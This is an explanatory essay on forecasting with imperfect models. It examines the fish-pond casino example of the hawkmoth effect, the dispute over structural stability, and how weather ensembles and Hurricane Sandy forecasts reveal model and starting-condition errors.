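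At odds of 32,768, a £100 bet on an empty bin pays almost £3.3 million, so a single win would bankrupt the casino. The casino would lose money more slowly at ordinary odds. The first punter never gets better than £2 for £1 and would need 73 wins in a row to take a million pounds, while the second would need at least 27.

The speed of the collapse also shows how large some of the errors must be. Suppose that half the casinos fail within five rounds. The punters at a casino must multiply their joint wealth by 112 to break it, so joint wealth, averaged over all the casinos, must have grown at least 56-fold, or by a factor of 2.24 per round. Since each punter stakes only a tenth of his wealth, at least one of them must at some point be making bets worth more than 13 times their price. An error of that size can still be invisible on a graph. For example, a bin to which the Freshman gives one point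 in 1,024 and the Senior gives 14 would look nearly empty in both forecasts.

A made-up case shows how the odds on an empty bin can decide the outcome. Suppose all the Freshman's points are in one bin, while 5% of the Senior's are in the next. The ninth punter spreads his 10% stake evenly over the 31 bins where the Freshman has no points.

| Probability assigned to an empty bin | One win multiplies the ninth punter's wealth by | Typical change per round |
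|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32,768 | 107 | up 14% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 4.2 | down 3% |

The casino will probably be ruined in time at the first price, and the punter at the second. Both rows use the same equations and forecasts, and differ only in the convention for empty bins.

The relative-entropy score for this pair of forecasts is about 0.05, which is close to perfect agreement. The score weights each bin by the Freshman's probability, so it gives almost no weight to outcomes he considers impossible, which are the ones that cost a casino most. This may be why every casino failed even though about a quarter of the starts still gave good forecasts at eight weeks. The casino is also a harsh test because the nine punters together cover every price, so the house can fail if the forecast is badly wrong in any one band.

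It seems very unlikely that empty bins alone would have ruined the casinos if the Freshman's map had been correct. Even an ensemble run under the correct map will sometimes leave empty a bin that later comes up, but with 1,024 points and 32 bins this would happen in at most about 1.1% of rounds on average. Most casinos failed within a few rounds, far too soon for such rare misses to be the cause. The wrong map had to put the points in the wrong bins first. The price set for empty bins may then have turned a moderate loss into immediate bankruptcy, and the simplest way to find out would be to repeat the 2,048 runs with a different price.

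### Shortening the odds

Frigg and colleagues propose that a forecaster who knows his model is imperfect should offer shorter odds than its probabilities imply. The Freshman could avoid all losses by paying winners only their stake back, but then nobody would play. He wants to offer the longest odds he can without going broke unexpectedly. Frigg and colleagues call these "sustainable odds" and compare his business to a cooperative insurance company, which tries to compensate its members fully at the lowest premiums that keep it solvent.

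They describe the method in terms of a betting quotient, which is one divided by the odds, or the price of a bet that pays £1. In the first casino the quotient was the forecast probability, and they tried two ways of raising it.

The first is a threshold, a minimum quotient such as 0.2 that the Freshman never goes below. A bin with a forecast probability of 0.5 still has a quotient of 0.5, but one with a probability of 0.01 now has a quotient of 0.2, so a £1 bet on it pays £5 instead of £100.

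The second is damping, which raises every quotient below 1:

quotient = 1 − β × (1 − forecast probability)

When β is 1, the quotients equal the forecast probabilities. When β is 0.8, a forecast probability of 0.5 becomes a quotient of 0.6, and a probability of zero becomes 0.2.

Frigg and colleagues then repeated the first run, in which seven punters had won, with each method at three strengths. The two methods gave the same number of winners. The third column below is not in their paper but follows from the punters' bands.

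| Threshold, or β for damping | Longest odds offered | Punters with nothing to bet on | Punters still winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, or β = 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1, or β = 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2, or β = 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Some of the improvement comes from punters being unable to bet. With a minimum quotient of 0.05, the casino offers no bets below 1/32, so the last four punters have no bets in their bands. As many as four of the five who stopped winning may have stopped because they could no longer play. Frigg and colleagues mention idle punters only for the strongest damping.

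In the top row, no bet paid more than £20 for £1, yet two punters still made money from the casino, so the extreme odds on empty bins weren't the only reason it lost, at least from this start. Frigg and colleagues don't say how quickly those two won, so we can't tell from this row whether a casino with a million pounds would have survived.

This protection makes betting on single bins expensive. American roulette has 38 slots but pays as if there were 36, so a gambler who covers every slot has to spend about £1.06 to guarantee a return of £1. In the Pond Casino with a threshold of 0.2, covering all 32 bins costs at least £6.40 for the same return. A gambler could do better by betting on a group of bins, because the threshold applies to the group as a whole.

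### Why the new odds are not probabilities

Unlike probabilities, the shortened quotients for an event and its opposite add up to more than 1. If the forecast gives an event a 95% chance, a threshold of 0.2 leaves the event's quotient at 0.95 but raises the opposite's from 0.05 to 0.2, for a total of 1.15.

Dividing everything by a common total doesn't repair this, as Frigg and colleagues show with three events whose forecast probabilities are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.2 raises the last two to 0.2, so the three numbers add up to 1.35. Dividing by 1.35 gives 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 1. But the same division lowers the quotient for the opposite of the first event from 0.2 to 0.15, so the first event and its opposite total only 0.85.

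Frigg and colleagues' more practical objection is that the casino may not stay solvent if it ignores the quotients for the opposites and treats 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 as ordinary probabilities. Rescaling to these values lengthens the odds on the two unlikely events again, from £5 to about £6.75.

Frigg and colleagues see the casino example as an argument about belief rather than business. They think going broke too fast is a symptom of holding stronger beliefs than the model can support, and that someone with an imperfect model shouldn't treat its probabilities as degrees of belief at all. They quote the philosopher Jon Williamson, who disagrees. He accepts that people buy and sell bets at different rates in practice, but thinks the single rate at which someone would do both, if forced to, is still a plausible measure of belief. Frigg and colleagues find that hard to defend when the person knows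 that the model behind the rate is wrong.

The standard argument for probabilities is that without them an opponent can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The Freshman is safe from this because he only sells bets, and a bettor who covers every outcome pays more than he can get back.

A more conventional response to model error is to spread probability over many possible models and average their forecasts. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the class of all possible models or find a non-arbitrary way to weight its members, and that the average would still differ from the true distribution. These are serious problems for a general theory, but a casino owner might settle for something cruder. He could mix nine parts of his forecast with one part spread evenly over the 32 bins. The result would still be a probability distribution, and no bin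 would pay more than £320 for £1. In the made-up case above, the ninth punter would then usually lose. No probability distribution can give every bin at least 0.05, as the threshold does, because 32 bins at 0.05 each add up to 1.6. Frigg and colleagues did not test milder corrections, so it is unclear whether the casino needs to go that far.

They also tested their own remedy from only one starting distribution. When the original odds failed in a single run, they repeated the run from 2,048 starts to show that the failure wasn't bad luck. They did not repeat the single run in which the shortened odds succeeded. At the usual 95% level, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. The threshold of 0.2 may also suit this start in particular, since they chose it by raising the minimum until the last winning punter stopped winning.

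## Whether the fish pond was itself an unrepresentative example

Frigg and colleagues ran the pond from 2,048 starting distributions, which answers the objection that the start was unlucky. But they used the same two maps every time, so someone could still argue that the pair of maps was unlucky and that most other slightly wrong models would have forecast well. Running more starts wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about the choice of models, and they tested only one pair.

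Frigg and colleagues themselves raise the worry that their results are specific to the logistic map, and they answer it with general mathematics instead of further simulations. That answer started a long dispute between their group, based at the London School of Economics, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg with various co-authors.

### The claim that the trouble is general

The mildest form of the hawkmoth effect, which Thompson and Smith (2013) describe on a conference poster, is only that a good approximation can still predict badly, and the fish pond proves that. The dispute is over the stronger claim that, in nearly all nonlinear models, small errors in the equations have the same effect as small errors in the starting point of a chaotic system. The 2014 paper's central claim is that a nonlinear model with "only the slightest" structural error cannot give probabilities suitable for making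 decisions.

The argument for the stronger version depends on structural stability. Suppose all the trajectories of a system are drawn on a rubber sheet. The system is structurally stable if, for every sufficiently small change to its equations, the sheet can be stretched, without tearing or folding, until the drawing matches the new trajectories. Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontrjagin, who introduced the idea in 1937 for systems with two variables, also required the stretching to be slight. For any distance ε, there must be a limit δ such that if the added terms and their slopes stay below δ, no point on the sheet has to move by more than ε.

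A pendulum without friction is not structurally stable. Its swings repeat forever, so its trajectories, plotted as position against speed, are closed loops. Even slight friction turns each loop into a spiral that winds down to rest, and stretching cannot turn a loop into a spiral.

Such failures are exceptional in systems with two variables. The mathematician Mauricio Peixoto proved in 1962 that every system in a broad class of two-variable systems has structurally stable systems arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this doesn't hold in higher dimensions, where some systems have no structurally stable neighbours. Frigg and colleagues add a 2004 argument by Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith that if a model's dynamics differ from the system's, no trajectory of the model will stay consistent with the observations, even allowing for measurement noise. In a second poster, Thompson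 and Smith (2014) state that complex systems do not generally have structural stability.

Frigg and colleagues then argue that if the true dynamics is structurally unstable, the same starting point will eventually evolve differently under the true equations and under the model. The two forecast distributions should therefore drift apart, with growing relative entropy. They call these steps "plausibility assumptions" and say they know of no rigorous proofs. They still want to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model would first have to argue that it is structurally stable.

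### A missing guarantee

Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that structural stability is a very demanding guarantee, and that lacking it does not mean a system's forecasts will fail. Stability requires every equation in some neighbourhood to behave well, so one badly behaved equation in each neighbourhood is enough to destroy it, even if all the others forecast almost perfectly. By contrast, the butterfly effect, in the strong form people usually mean, is a claim about almost all nearby starting points.

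| | Butterfly effect, strong form | Lack of structural stability |
|---|---|---|
| Which neighbours go astray | Almost all nearby starts | At least one equation in every neighbourhood |
| How far they go | As far as the system allows | Possibly a tiny distance |
| How fast | The gap grows exponentially | The definition gives no rate |

In their summary, the butterfly effect makes things as bad as possible, while structural instability "merely says they will not be maximally good".

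The pendulum shows how large the difference can be. If friction makes each swing 0.001% smaller than the last, the loops become spirals and the rubber-sheet test fails. But after 1,000 swings the frictionless model overstates the size of the swing by only 1%. Nabergall and his co-authors use the solar system as their example, since astronomers predict it very well despite its structural instability.

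They also object to how Frigg and colleagues use Smale's theorem to support a claim about what usually happens. The theorem concerns whether structurally stable systems are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given system. Density does not determine how large a share of systems is stable. The rational numbers are dense among the real numbers, yet a real number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being rational.

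The Freshman's own equation is an even better example of why "dense" doesn't mean "most". If the 4 in the logistic map is replaced with a slightly smaller number *r*, the population settles into a repeating cycle for some values of *r* and stays chaotic for others. Mathematicians have proved that between any two values of *r*, however close, there is a whole interval of values that give a repeating cycle, so these values are dense. They have also proved that nearly all values close to 4 give chaos, with the share approaching 100% as *r* approaches 4.

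The critics are clearly right that Smale's result is weaker than the argument requires. It shows that stable systems are not dense in higher dimensions, so at least one region of the space of equations contains none of them. It doesn't establish how large that region is or whether the equations of the atmosphere are in it.

### No natural way to draw an equation at random

The natural measure gave Frigg and colleagues a sensible rule for drawing starts, because it is based on how often the pond's population is at each density. There is no similar measure for drawing equations, because the population follows the same map all the time.

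There is also no even-handed way to assign probabilities to the maps within 0.005 of the logistic map. These maps form a ball, and because a curve can bend in infinitely many independent ways, the ball has room for infinitely many smaller balls of equal radius that don't overlap. An even-handed rule would give each smaller ball the same probability. If that probability were positive, the total would exceed one, and if it were zero, the total could not reach one. People can still choose a rule that favours some kinds of bend over others, but any failure rate will then depend on their choice.

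Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that function spaces "do not come equipped with measures" when they reject averaging forecasts over all possible models. But without a measure, their general claim that most nearby models mislead has no definite meaning. The same problem applies to the claim that the pond was a fluke and most slightly wrong models are fine. As with starting points, someone first has to name a population of models and a rule for drawing from it.

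### Two theorems about small errors

The critics also dispute that the Freshman's map is close to the true one. Frigg and colleagues measure closeness by the largest error over one week, which is 0.005. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* contains two theorems that are supposed to show how little this number means.

The first starts with any map *f* that keeps its values within fixed limits, such as the logistic map. Take any other bounded function *g* and any tolerance. Then there are numbers η and δ for which the mixture

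new map = η × *f* + δ × *g*

differs from *f* by no more than the tolerance in one step. The proof is short. Choose η so close to 1 that the change to *f* uses up at most half the tolerance, and choose δ so small that the added piece uses up at most the other half. In the pond both functions peak at 1. A tolerance of 0.005 therefore allows someone to remove up to 0.25% of the logistic map and add up to 0.25% of any function with the same limits.

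Maps within 0.005 of the Freshman's therefore contain every kind of ingredient. Frigg and colleagues chose one of them, and nothing shows that it resembles the mistakes scientists make when they build models. The strongest use of the theorem is to show that the pond is a single hand-picked example.

The critics also say that some neighbours will remain arbitrarily close to the logistic map for all future times. The theorem doesn't show this, and for smooth maps it appears to be false. If two maps give even slightly different densities for next week, the logistic map then doubles that gap every week on average. So Frigg and colleagues are right that, in a chaotic system, even a tiny structural error eventually spoils a point forecast from at least some starts, but how soon this happens remains an open question. A model with a tenth of the error goes wrong only about 3.3 weeks later, because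 3.3 doublings make a factor of ten. But that delay may be enough if uncertainty about the start has already made the forecast vague by then.

The second theorem is that, for any tolerance, there are infinitely many polynomials whose coefficients are all about 1 in size but whose values stay within that tolerance of zero everywhere between 0 and 1. This is possible because their terms cancel. For example, *x*¹⁰⁰ − *x*¹⁰¹ has coefficients of 1 and −1 but never exceeds 0.004 between 0 and 1. The critics conclude that large changes to an equation can be made to look small. They plot the pond's missing term from −2 to 3 to show that it isn't small.

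This objection is much less convincing. The fish density never leaves the range from 0 to 1, so the formula's behavior at 3 is irrelevant. The critics also find it suspicious that the error is only 0.005 when the second curve makes up 10% of the true map, forty times the 0.25% that their first theorem allows. But the second curve is never more than 0.05 away from the logistic map, so mixing in a tenth of it moves the map by at most 0.005.

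Their derivation of the difference between the two maps also contains an algebraic mistake. It puts the largest difference at a half-full pond, where the two maps agree exactly, although the maximum of 0.005 is correct.

They make a better point about slopes. Two maps can have nearly the same values but very different slopes, and slopes control how quickly errors grow. But the slopes of the two pond maps never differ by more than 0.08, on a map whose slope runs from 4 to −4, so the maps are close by any reasonable standard within the range that matters.

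### The Freshman's map from a slightly different start

The critics point out that the pond doesn't fit the theory that was meant to generalise it. The modern definition of structural stability for maps applies only to maps that can be run backwards, which rules out the logistic map because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. Under a definition loose enough to cover all maps, even a rule that sends every density to the same constant would count as unstable. The critics mention in a footnote that at least one textbook definition doesn't require reversibility, but under that definition the logistic map is stable for many values of *r*.

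The two pond maps do match each other after stretching, though neither the 2014 paper nor *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* checks this. Both maps rise smoothly from 0 at an empty pond to 1 at a half-full pond, then fall back to 0 at a full one. They also satisfy a technical condition (a negative Schwarzian derivative), so a standard theorem implies that some stretching of the range from 0 to 1 turns every trajectory of one map into a trajectory of the other. A numerical estimate shows that this stretching moves no density by more than about 0.002.

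For every path the fish population can take, the Freshman's map has a path that starts within about 0.002 of it and stays that close forever. In the earlier example, the pond started at exactly 0.3, and by week ten the Freshman was wrong by 0.304. Here is the same example with an extra column, in which the Freshman's map starts from 0.299624.

| Week | True map from 0.3 | Freshman's map from 0.3 | Freshman's map from 0.299624 |
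|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.345 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 9 | 0.903 | 0.989 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

From a starting value that is wrong by less than 0.0004, the wrong map stays within about 0.002 of the right answer for ten weeks. The Freshman's model could therefore produce a good forecast, but not from an exact fish count.

The pond is therefore an example of forecasts failing even though the two maps are related as structural stability would guarantee. Almost half of the eight-week forecasts misled the Freshman. Structural stability guarantees only that a good path exists from some nearby starting point, so a forecaster who starts from the measured point can still go badly wrong. Frigg and colleagues write that the true dynamics "has to be structurally stable" for the Freshman's model to give close results. The pendulum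 shows that this isn't necessary. The pond shows that it wouldn't be enough either, so a modeller who met their demand and proved that her model was structurally stable would not have shown that its forecasts were any good.

The critics also overstate the guarantee. They say it means that trajectories of similar equations stay close for their entire history, but in a chaotic system that holds only if someone adjusts the starting points.

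The check also bears on the claim about the "slightest" structural error. In the pond, the wrong map throws the forecast off about as much as moving the start by up to 0.002. Two forecasts from the same cluster of starting points can separate completely only if the cluster is narrower than that shift. So in the cases where they did separate, most of the 1,024 points must have been within about 0.001 of the true start. This is a tighter limit than the 0.003 inferred from the cluster's spreading alone.

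This is why a rougher fish count would have prevented many of the failures. The Freshman's cluster would then usually have included starts that track the real population. A map with a hundredth of the error would have had the same benefit without making the counts less precise. The size of the shift also varies with density and is close to zero at some densities, which may be why about a quarter of the forecasts came out well.

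So the Freshman fails when his model is less accurate than his measurements. This is close to what Nabergall and his co-authors informally call structural chaos, in which errors in the model ruin a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does. Structural chaos can be a serious problem, but whether it occurs depends on the relative size of the model and measurement errors, and a tiny structural error doesn't always cause it.

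The pond may be unrepresentative in a way that favours the Freshman. If Judd and Smith are right, the models that scientists use for complicated systems usually have no path that stays consistent with the observations, so no correction to the starting point could fix the forecast.

### What each side still maintains

Frigg and Smith replied in 2022, after Winsberg and his co-authors had published at least four papers against them. They reject the criticisms and state their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error places in-principle limits on the model's ability to give probabilities fit for decisions.

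They present this as a restatement, but it is narrower than the 2014 sentence about any nonlinear model with the slightest error. The condition avoids the argument over how common instability is, but it doesn't answer the objection about what instability implies. A frictionless pendulum meets the condition and can still be forecast well for a thousand swings. A limit that exists in principle may also lie well beyond any date a forecaster cares about.

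The critics agree that small differences between models can produce large differences in their predictions, and that this is a real problem in some situations. One of their examples is the viscosity of air, which plays no role in most of the flow around an aeroplane, but if it is left out of the equations, the wings produce no lift. Another is the ozone hole. A model without the chemical reactions on polar stratospheric clouds will never produce one, whatever state it starts from. The critics also accept that meteorologists attribute most of the growth of error in weather forecasts to the models, and they mention two models that disagreed about the path of Hurricane Sandy.

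The critics conclude that whether model error matters must be judged case by case, with evidence about the particular model and the decision it is meant to inform. They distinguish known deficiencies, such as a coarse grid or a missing process, from the mere possibility of an infinitesimal error in the equations. Scientists already worry about the first kind, and the critics see no reason to think the second produces uncertainty that matters for decisions. The distinction is reasonable, but it is easier to draw afterwards. Before scientists discovered the reactions on polar clouds, nobody knew the models were missing them.

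Other papers in the dispute are mostly about what the pond example is supposed to prove. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat it as an argument by analogy and look for differences that limit how far the analogy applies. One difference, which they had also raised elsewhere, is that climate projections aren't meant to depend on the starting state. They describe how long-run averages respond to something like a rise in greenhouse gases. The pond's eight-week forecasts did depend on the starting state, and the disagreement between the apprentices had largely faded by week 32.

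In the 2015 paper *Structural Chaos*, Conor Mayo-Wilson tried to supply the definition that the analogy with chaos needs, for a property he called structural mixing. In the critics' version, a system has this property if, for any starting point and any target region, there is a time after which there is always some equation in the neighbourhood that puts the system in that region. This is much closer to chaos than a mere lack of structural stability. It would mean that a forecaster who knew the equations only approximately could eventually rule nothing out. But the definition requires only that some neighbouring equation reach the region, so it doesn't establish what share of neighbouring equations would mislead.

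Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, asks what abstract results about the shape of trajectories can contribute to modelling projects that mainly need numbers. He notes that "sensitive dependence" needs a precise definition for equations as well as for starting points. This matters because, as the pond maps show, two systems can have the same shape in the topologist's sense and still give very different eight-week forecasts.

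The dispute is heated partly because of climate policy. Frigg and colleagues specifically criticized UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that included the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They add in a footnote that their criticism casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support.

In the 2017 version of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall and his co-authors call that reassurance empty. To attribute warming to human activity, scientists must use a model to estimate what the climate would have done without that activity. If every slightly wrong nonlinear model were untrustworthy, this evidence would be untrustworthy too. That implication shows that the footnote is too comforting and is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

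### How far the 2,048 reruns reach

Even if the critics are right about generality, the reruns still rule out an unlucky start as the explanation for this pair of maps, and nothing in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* affects that result.

The reruns can't provide a failure rate for models, because Frigg and colleagues tested only one pair, however many starts they used. Even if they had drawn that pair at random from a defined population, one failure in one trial would rule out only failure rates below 5%, at the usual 95% level. But they built the pair as an illustration, which creates the same selection problem as picking out a model's one bad forecast, and using more starts doesn't reduce that problem.

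To run the missing test for the pond, an investigator would need to define a population of wrong maps and a rule for drawing their coefficients. The population could be, for example, all polynomials up to the fourth degree that stay between 0 and 1 and never differ from the true map by more than 0.005. She could then draw 300 maps, run each from the same 2,048 starting distributions, and report how the share of misleading forecasts varies from map to map. With 1,024 points per distribution and eight simulated weeks, that comes to about five billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

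The answer would apply only to her rule. A second investigator who drew maps with larger errors near an empty pond might get a different rate, and neither rule would be the correct one. If several quite different rules all gave high failure rates, it would be hard to call the original pair a fluke. If the rates ranged from 2% to 60%, the claim that the trouble is general would have no clear support, and people would have to ask which rule best describes the errors modellers make. She should also vary the precision of the fish counts, which partly determines whether an error of this size matters.

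For large scientific models, the true equations are unknown, so researchers cannot draw wrong ones from within a fixed distance of them. They can instead list candidate structures and assign each a probability. *Climate nonlinearities selection uncertainty projections and damages* describes a study that does this with a selection parameter, which switches on one of several proposed nonlinearities or slow feedbacks in a climate model. A version in which the strength of the feedback varies with temperature best fitted the record of global surface temperature, but the other versions together held more than half of the probability. A forecaster who kept only the best-fitting version would therefore have discarded most of the uncertainty about structure.

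A list like this can answer the question, but only for the models on it. Thompson and Smith warn in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, an abstract for a talk, that the diversity among existing models may be a poor guide to how likely any of them is to be adequate. Modellers share textbooks, computer code and blind spots, so twenty models may all leave out the same process. A shared mistake like this could explain a failure that recurs across the models, or good agreement among them. Comparing their forecasts with what later happened can reveal such a mistake, if the forecasts come due often enough to tally the results.

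## Failed weather forecasts rerun with other starting conditions and other models

Weather services learn within days how each forecast turned out, so they can count failures over thousands of trials. But nobody knows the exact equations of the atmosphere, so they can't check a failed forecast against a perfect model and have to use other imperfect models as controls.

### How often reality should fall outside the ensemble

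The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services across Europe. It begins each forecast by combining the previous one with new readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations, a step called data assimilation. The result, called the analysis, is forecasters' best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.

ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere's starting state contains errors, so it repeats the data assimilation that produces the estimate with slightly altered observations to see how much the results differ. It combines those differences with disturbances that grow quickly in the model to create 50 alternative starting states, and runs the model once from each. It also randomly varies how each run handles processes such as clouds, so the runs differ slightly in the model as well as the starting state.

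Suppose the 50 runs give 50 temperatures for Vienna next Tuesday. Sorted from coldest to warmest, they leave 51 places where the real temperature could fall: below all of them, between two neighbours, or above all of them. If the ensemble is sound, the real atmosphere behaves like one more member, and each place is equally likely. The chance that reality falls outside all 50 members is then

2/51 ≈ 3.9%

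Even a sound ensemble misses completely about once in 26 forecasts. A service that issues daily forecasts for 100 cities should average about four such misses a day, so anyone who wants to discredit it can find a new example every day.

To check an ensemble, forecasters record where the observed value ranks among its members in each of many forecasts and plot the counts as a bar chart called a rank histogram. A 50-member ensemble has 51 possible ranks, and the two outermost are misses, where the observed value falls outside the ensemble's range. Over 510 independent forecasts, each rank should come up about 10 times, which gives about 20 misses with a standard deviation of 4.4. A total of 45 would be more than five standard deviations too high. If the extra misses occur at both ends, the ensemble is too narrow, and if they are all at the warm end, it is too cold. If forecast errors follow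 a bell curve and the ensemble has only half the spread it should, misses will occur about 27% of the time instead of 4%.

A flat histogram doesn't prove that a model is good. Fifty temperatures taken from the same date in 50 past years would give a roughly flat one, apart from the effect of a changing climate, even though they contain no forecast. Opposite errors can also cancel out, as they did in the banks' risk figures before and during the financial crisis.

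In summer 2023, about 6% of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of a conventional forecast ensemble, according to *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026). That is about one and a half times the rate expected of a reliable 50-member ensemble, but it matches the rate expected with 32 members. There were far fewer independent misses than missed temperatures, because one heatwave can push temperatures across a whole region outside the forecast range. The same study used a machine-learning ensemble of 7,424 members to cover a wider range of outcomes. Larger ensembles should miss less often, and a reliable one of that size would miss only about once in 3,700 forecasts.

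### Starts that often lead to bad forecasts

Meteorologists call an exceptionally poor forecast a bust. In a case study of one from April 2011, ECMWF describes the usual scores, which compare the predicted and actual height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about five and a half kilometres up. One score is the typical size of the height error. The other is the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of departures from normal, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and around zero for a useless one. Researchers usually count a six-day forecast over Europe as a bust when the correlation is below 0.4 and the typical height error is more than 60 metres.

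Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues (2013) studied these six-day failures in *Characteristics of Occasional Poor Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for Europe*. ECMWF regularly upgrades its operational model, so a count of operational busts would mix several models. Its researchers instead used ERA-Interim, a reconstruction of past weather for which ECMWF kept one version of the model throughout. They found 584 busts, according to *Investigating the dynamics of error growth in ECMWF medium‐range forecast busts*. ERA-Interim includes two forecasts a day, so 584 would be 4% of the forecasts over twenty years.

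The failed forecasts often began in similar weather. In spring, they tended to start with a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains, warm, moist air flowing north ahead of it, and plenty of energy for thunderstorms, according to *A case study of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012). Rodwell and colleagues suspected that the model handled large clusters of thunderstorms over North America badly, and that the error had spread to Europe by day six.

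"Bad luck" is a poor name for such a start, because a forecaster can see the trough over the Rockies on the day she issues the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that such a trough occurs on 10% of days and precedes half of all failed forecasts. If 4% of all forecasts fail, the failure rate is 20% on days with a trough and about 2% on other days, so the overall rate greatly understates the risk when a trough is present.

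She would still want to know why those starts fail. Rodwell found that forecasts from them are more sensitive to the initial conditions, which would make them harder even for a perfect model. But a model that handles thunderstorms poorly could also produce these failures. A rank histogram for those days alone would help distinguish the two explanations. If reality still fell outside the range of the 50 ensemble members about 2 times in 51, the ensemble would have widened enough to cover the extra uncertainty, and the days would just be hard to forecast. If it fell outside much more often, the fault would lie in the model or in the way the centre chooses its starts.

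A list of failed forecasts can't show how risky a weather pattern is, because a trough that precedes failures may also precede many good forecasts. *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) compares the worst and best six-day forecasts from 1979 to 2023. It also adjusts for the season, because a fixed threshold would pick out more failures at times of year when forecasting is harder. This design is better for identifying risky starting conditions, but it should also include the ordinary forecasts in between.

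### Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy struck New Jersey on the night of 29 October 2012 after an unusual turn to the west. A week earlier, the main European and American forecasts had disagreed about whether it would reach the coast. *Evaluation of forecasts for hurricane Sandy* (Magnusson, Thorpe and colleagues, 2013) compared ECMWF's ensemble with the one from the American National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP).

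| Days before landfall | European ensemble (50 members) | American ensemble (20 members) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Most heading for the coast, about 10 out to sea | Most out to sea, only a few correct |
| 5 | Clear majority near the real track | Most too far north |
| 3 | All but one near the real track, but mostly 12 hours late | Better timing than the European ensemble |

Even the European forecasts did not predict the storm's landfall much more than a week ahead. Nine days before landfall, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast showed the storm heading out to sea. The forecast made a day later showed it coming ashore in nearly the right place. Eight and a half days ahead, the ensemble gave about a 20% probability of extreme winds near New York Harbour.

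Hurricane Sandy greatly improved ECMWF's reputation, but one storm is weak evidence about which ensemble is better. Seven days ahead, roughly 80% of the European members predicted landfall. If three of the 20 American members did too, the European ensemble made landfall about five times as likely as the American one did. A season of ordinary forecasts provides much stronger evidence. Sandy also wasn't picked at random, because people chose to discuss it after the two ensembles disagreed.

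*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* cites the ECMWF memo to support its claim that model differences mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions in the forecasts of Sandy. The memo's comparison can't establish that, because the European and American ensembles used different models and different analyses, and either could have caused the disagreement. One member of the European ensemble from five days ahead followed a track very similar to the main American forecast, so ECMWF's own model could make a similar mistake with slightly different starting conditions and random variations.

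Other ECMWF experiments used the same model with worse starting conditions. In *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy*, McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut (2013) repeated the assimilation, leaving out different kinds of satellite data. Removing data from polar-orbiting satellites had the largest effect. Without that data, the forecast from about four days ahead kept Sandy out at sea, as the news report *Study shows polar-orbiting satellite data was key to pinpointing Sandy's track* (2012) describes.

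That result came from a single rerun. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated the test with an ensemble, the missing data lowered the probability of a damaging landfall in most of the forecasts but didn't eliminate it. From four days ahead, some members still brought the storm ashore, as did the run from the central analysis. The comparison slightly favored the degraded ensemble, because its assimilation had more time to collect observations. The satellites seem to have made a correct forecast more likely, though one was possible without them.

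Two other studies found that starting conditions mattered within a single model. Munsell and Zhang (2014) ran one model from many starting conditions and found that small uncertainties in the winds steering the storm made the tracks diverge. In *Diagnosis of the Source of GFS Medium-Range Track Errors in Hurricane Sandy*, Torn, Whitaker and colleagues (2015) studied an experimental ensemble of the American model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), and found that the runs that wrongly sent the storm east had started with drier air near it.

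Hurricane Sandy was near a point where the large-scale winds split, so a small difference early in a forecast could send the predicted storm either way. That difference could come from the starting conditions or from the model.

### Changing the model while keeping the start

Thunderstorm clouds are smaller than the grid squares of a global model, so the model estimates their combined effect with a set of formulas called a cumulus parameterisation, or convection scheme. ECMWF and NCEP used different schemes. Bassill (2014), in *Accuracy of early GFS and ECMWF Sandy (2012) track forecasts*, tested whether that difference alone could explain why their forecasts of Sandy's track disagreed.

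The experiments used a third model, built for research, in which the user can swap one scheme for another. Bassill took starting conditions from the American system at four times on 23 and 24 October and ran two forecasts of seven and a half days from each. One used the American scheme, the other used a scheme like ECMWF's, and all other settings were the same. The storm tracks split as they had in the operational forecasts, with both coarse and fine grids. With schemes like ECMWF's, the research model's forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's own up to a week before landfall.

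Together with the operational forecasts, these results fill three of the four cells in a table of start and model.

| | Convection scheme like ECMWF's | American convection scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **European start** | Landfall (ECMWF's forecast) | Not among Bassill's pairs |
| **American start** | Landfall (Bassill) | Out to sea (NCEP's forecast and Bassill) |

The operational forecasts supply only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The start and the model both differ between those two cells, so either could explain the difference in the forecasts. Running the American model from thousands of starts would add results to the right-hand column, but it wouldn't show what a different model would have done from the same starts. The bottom row makes that comparison for the American start. A different convection scheme brought the storm ashore from that start, so the American forecast didn't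 fail only because of where it started.

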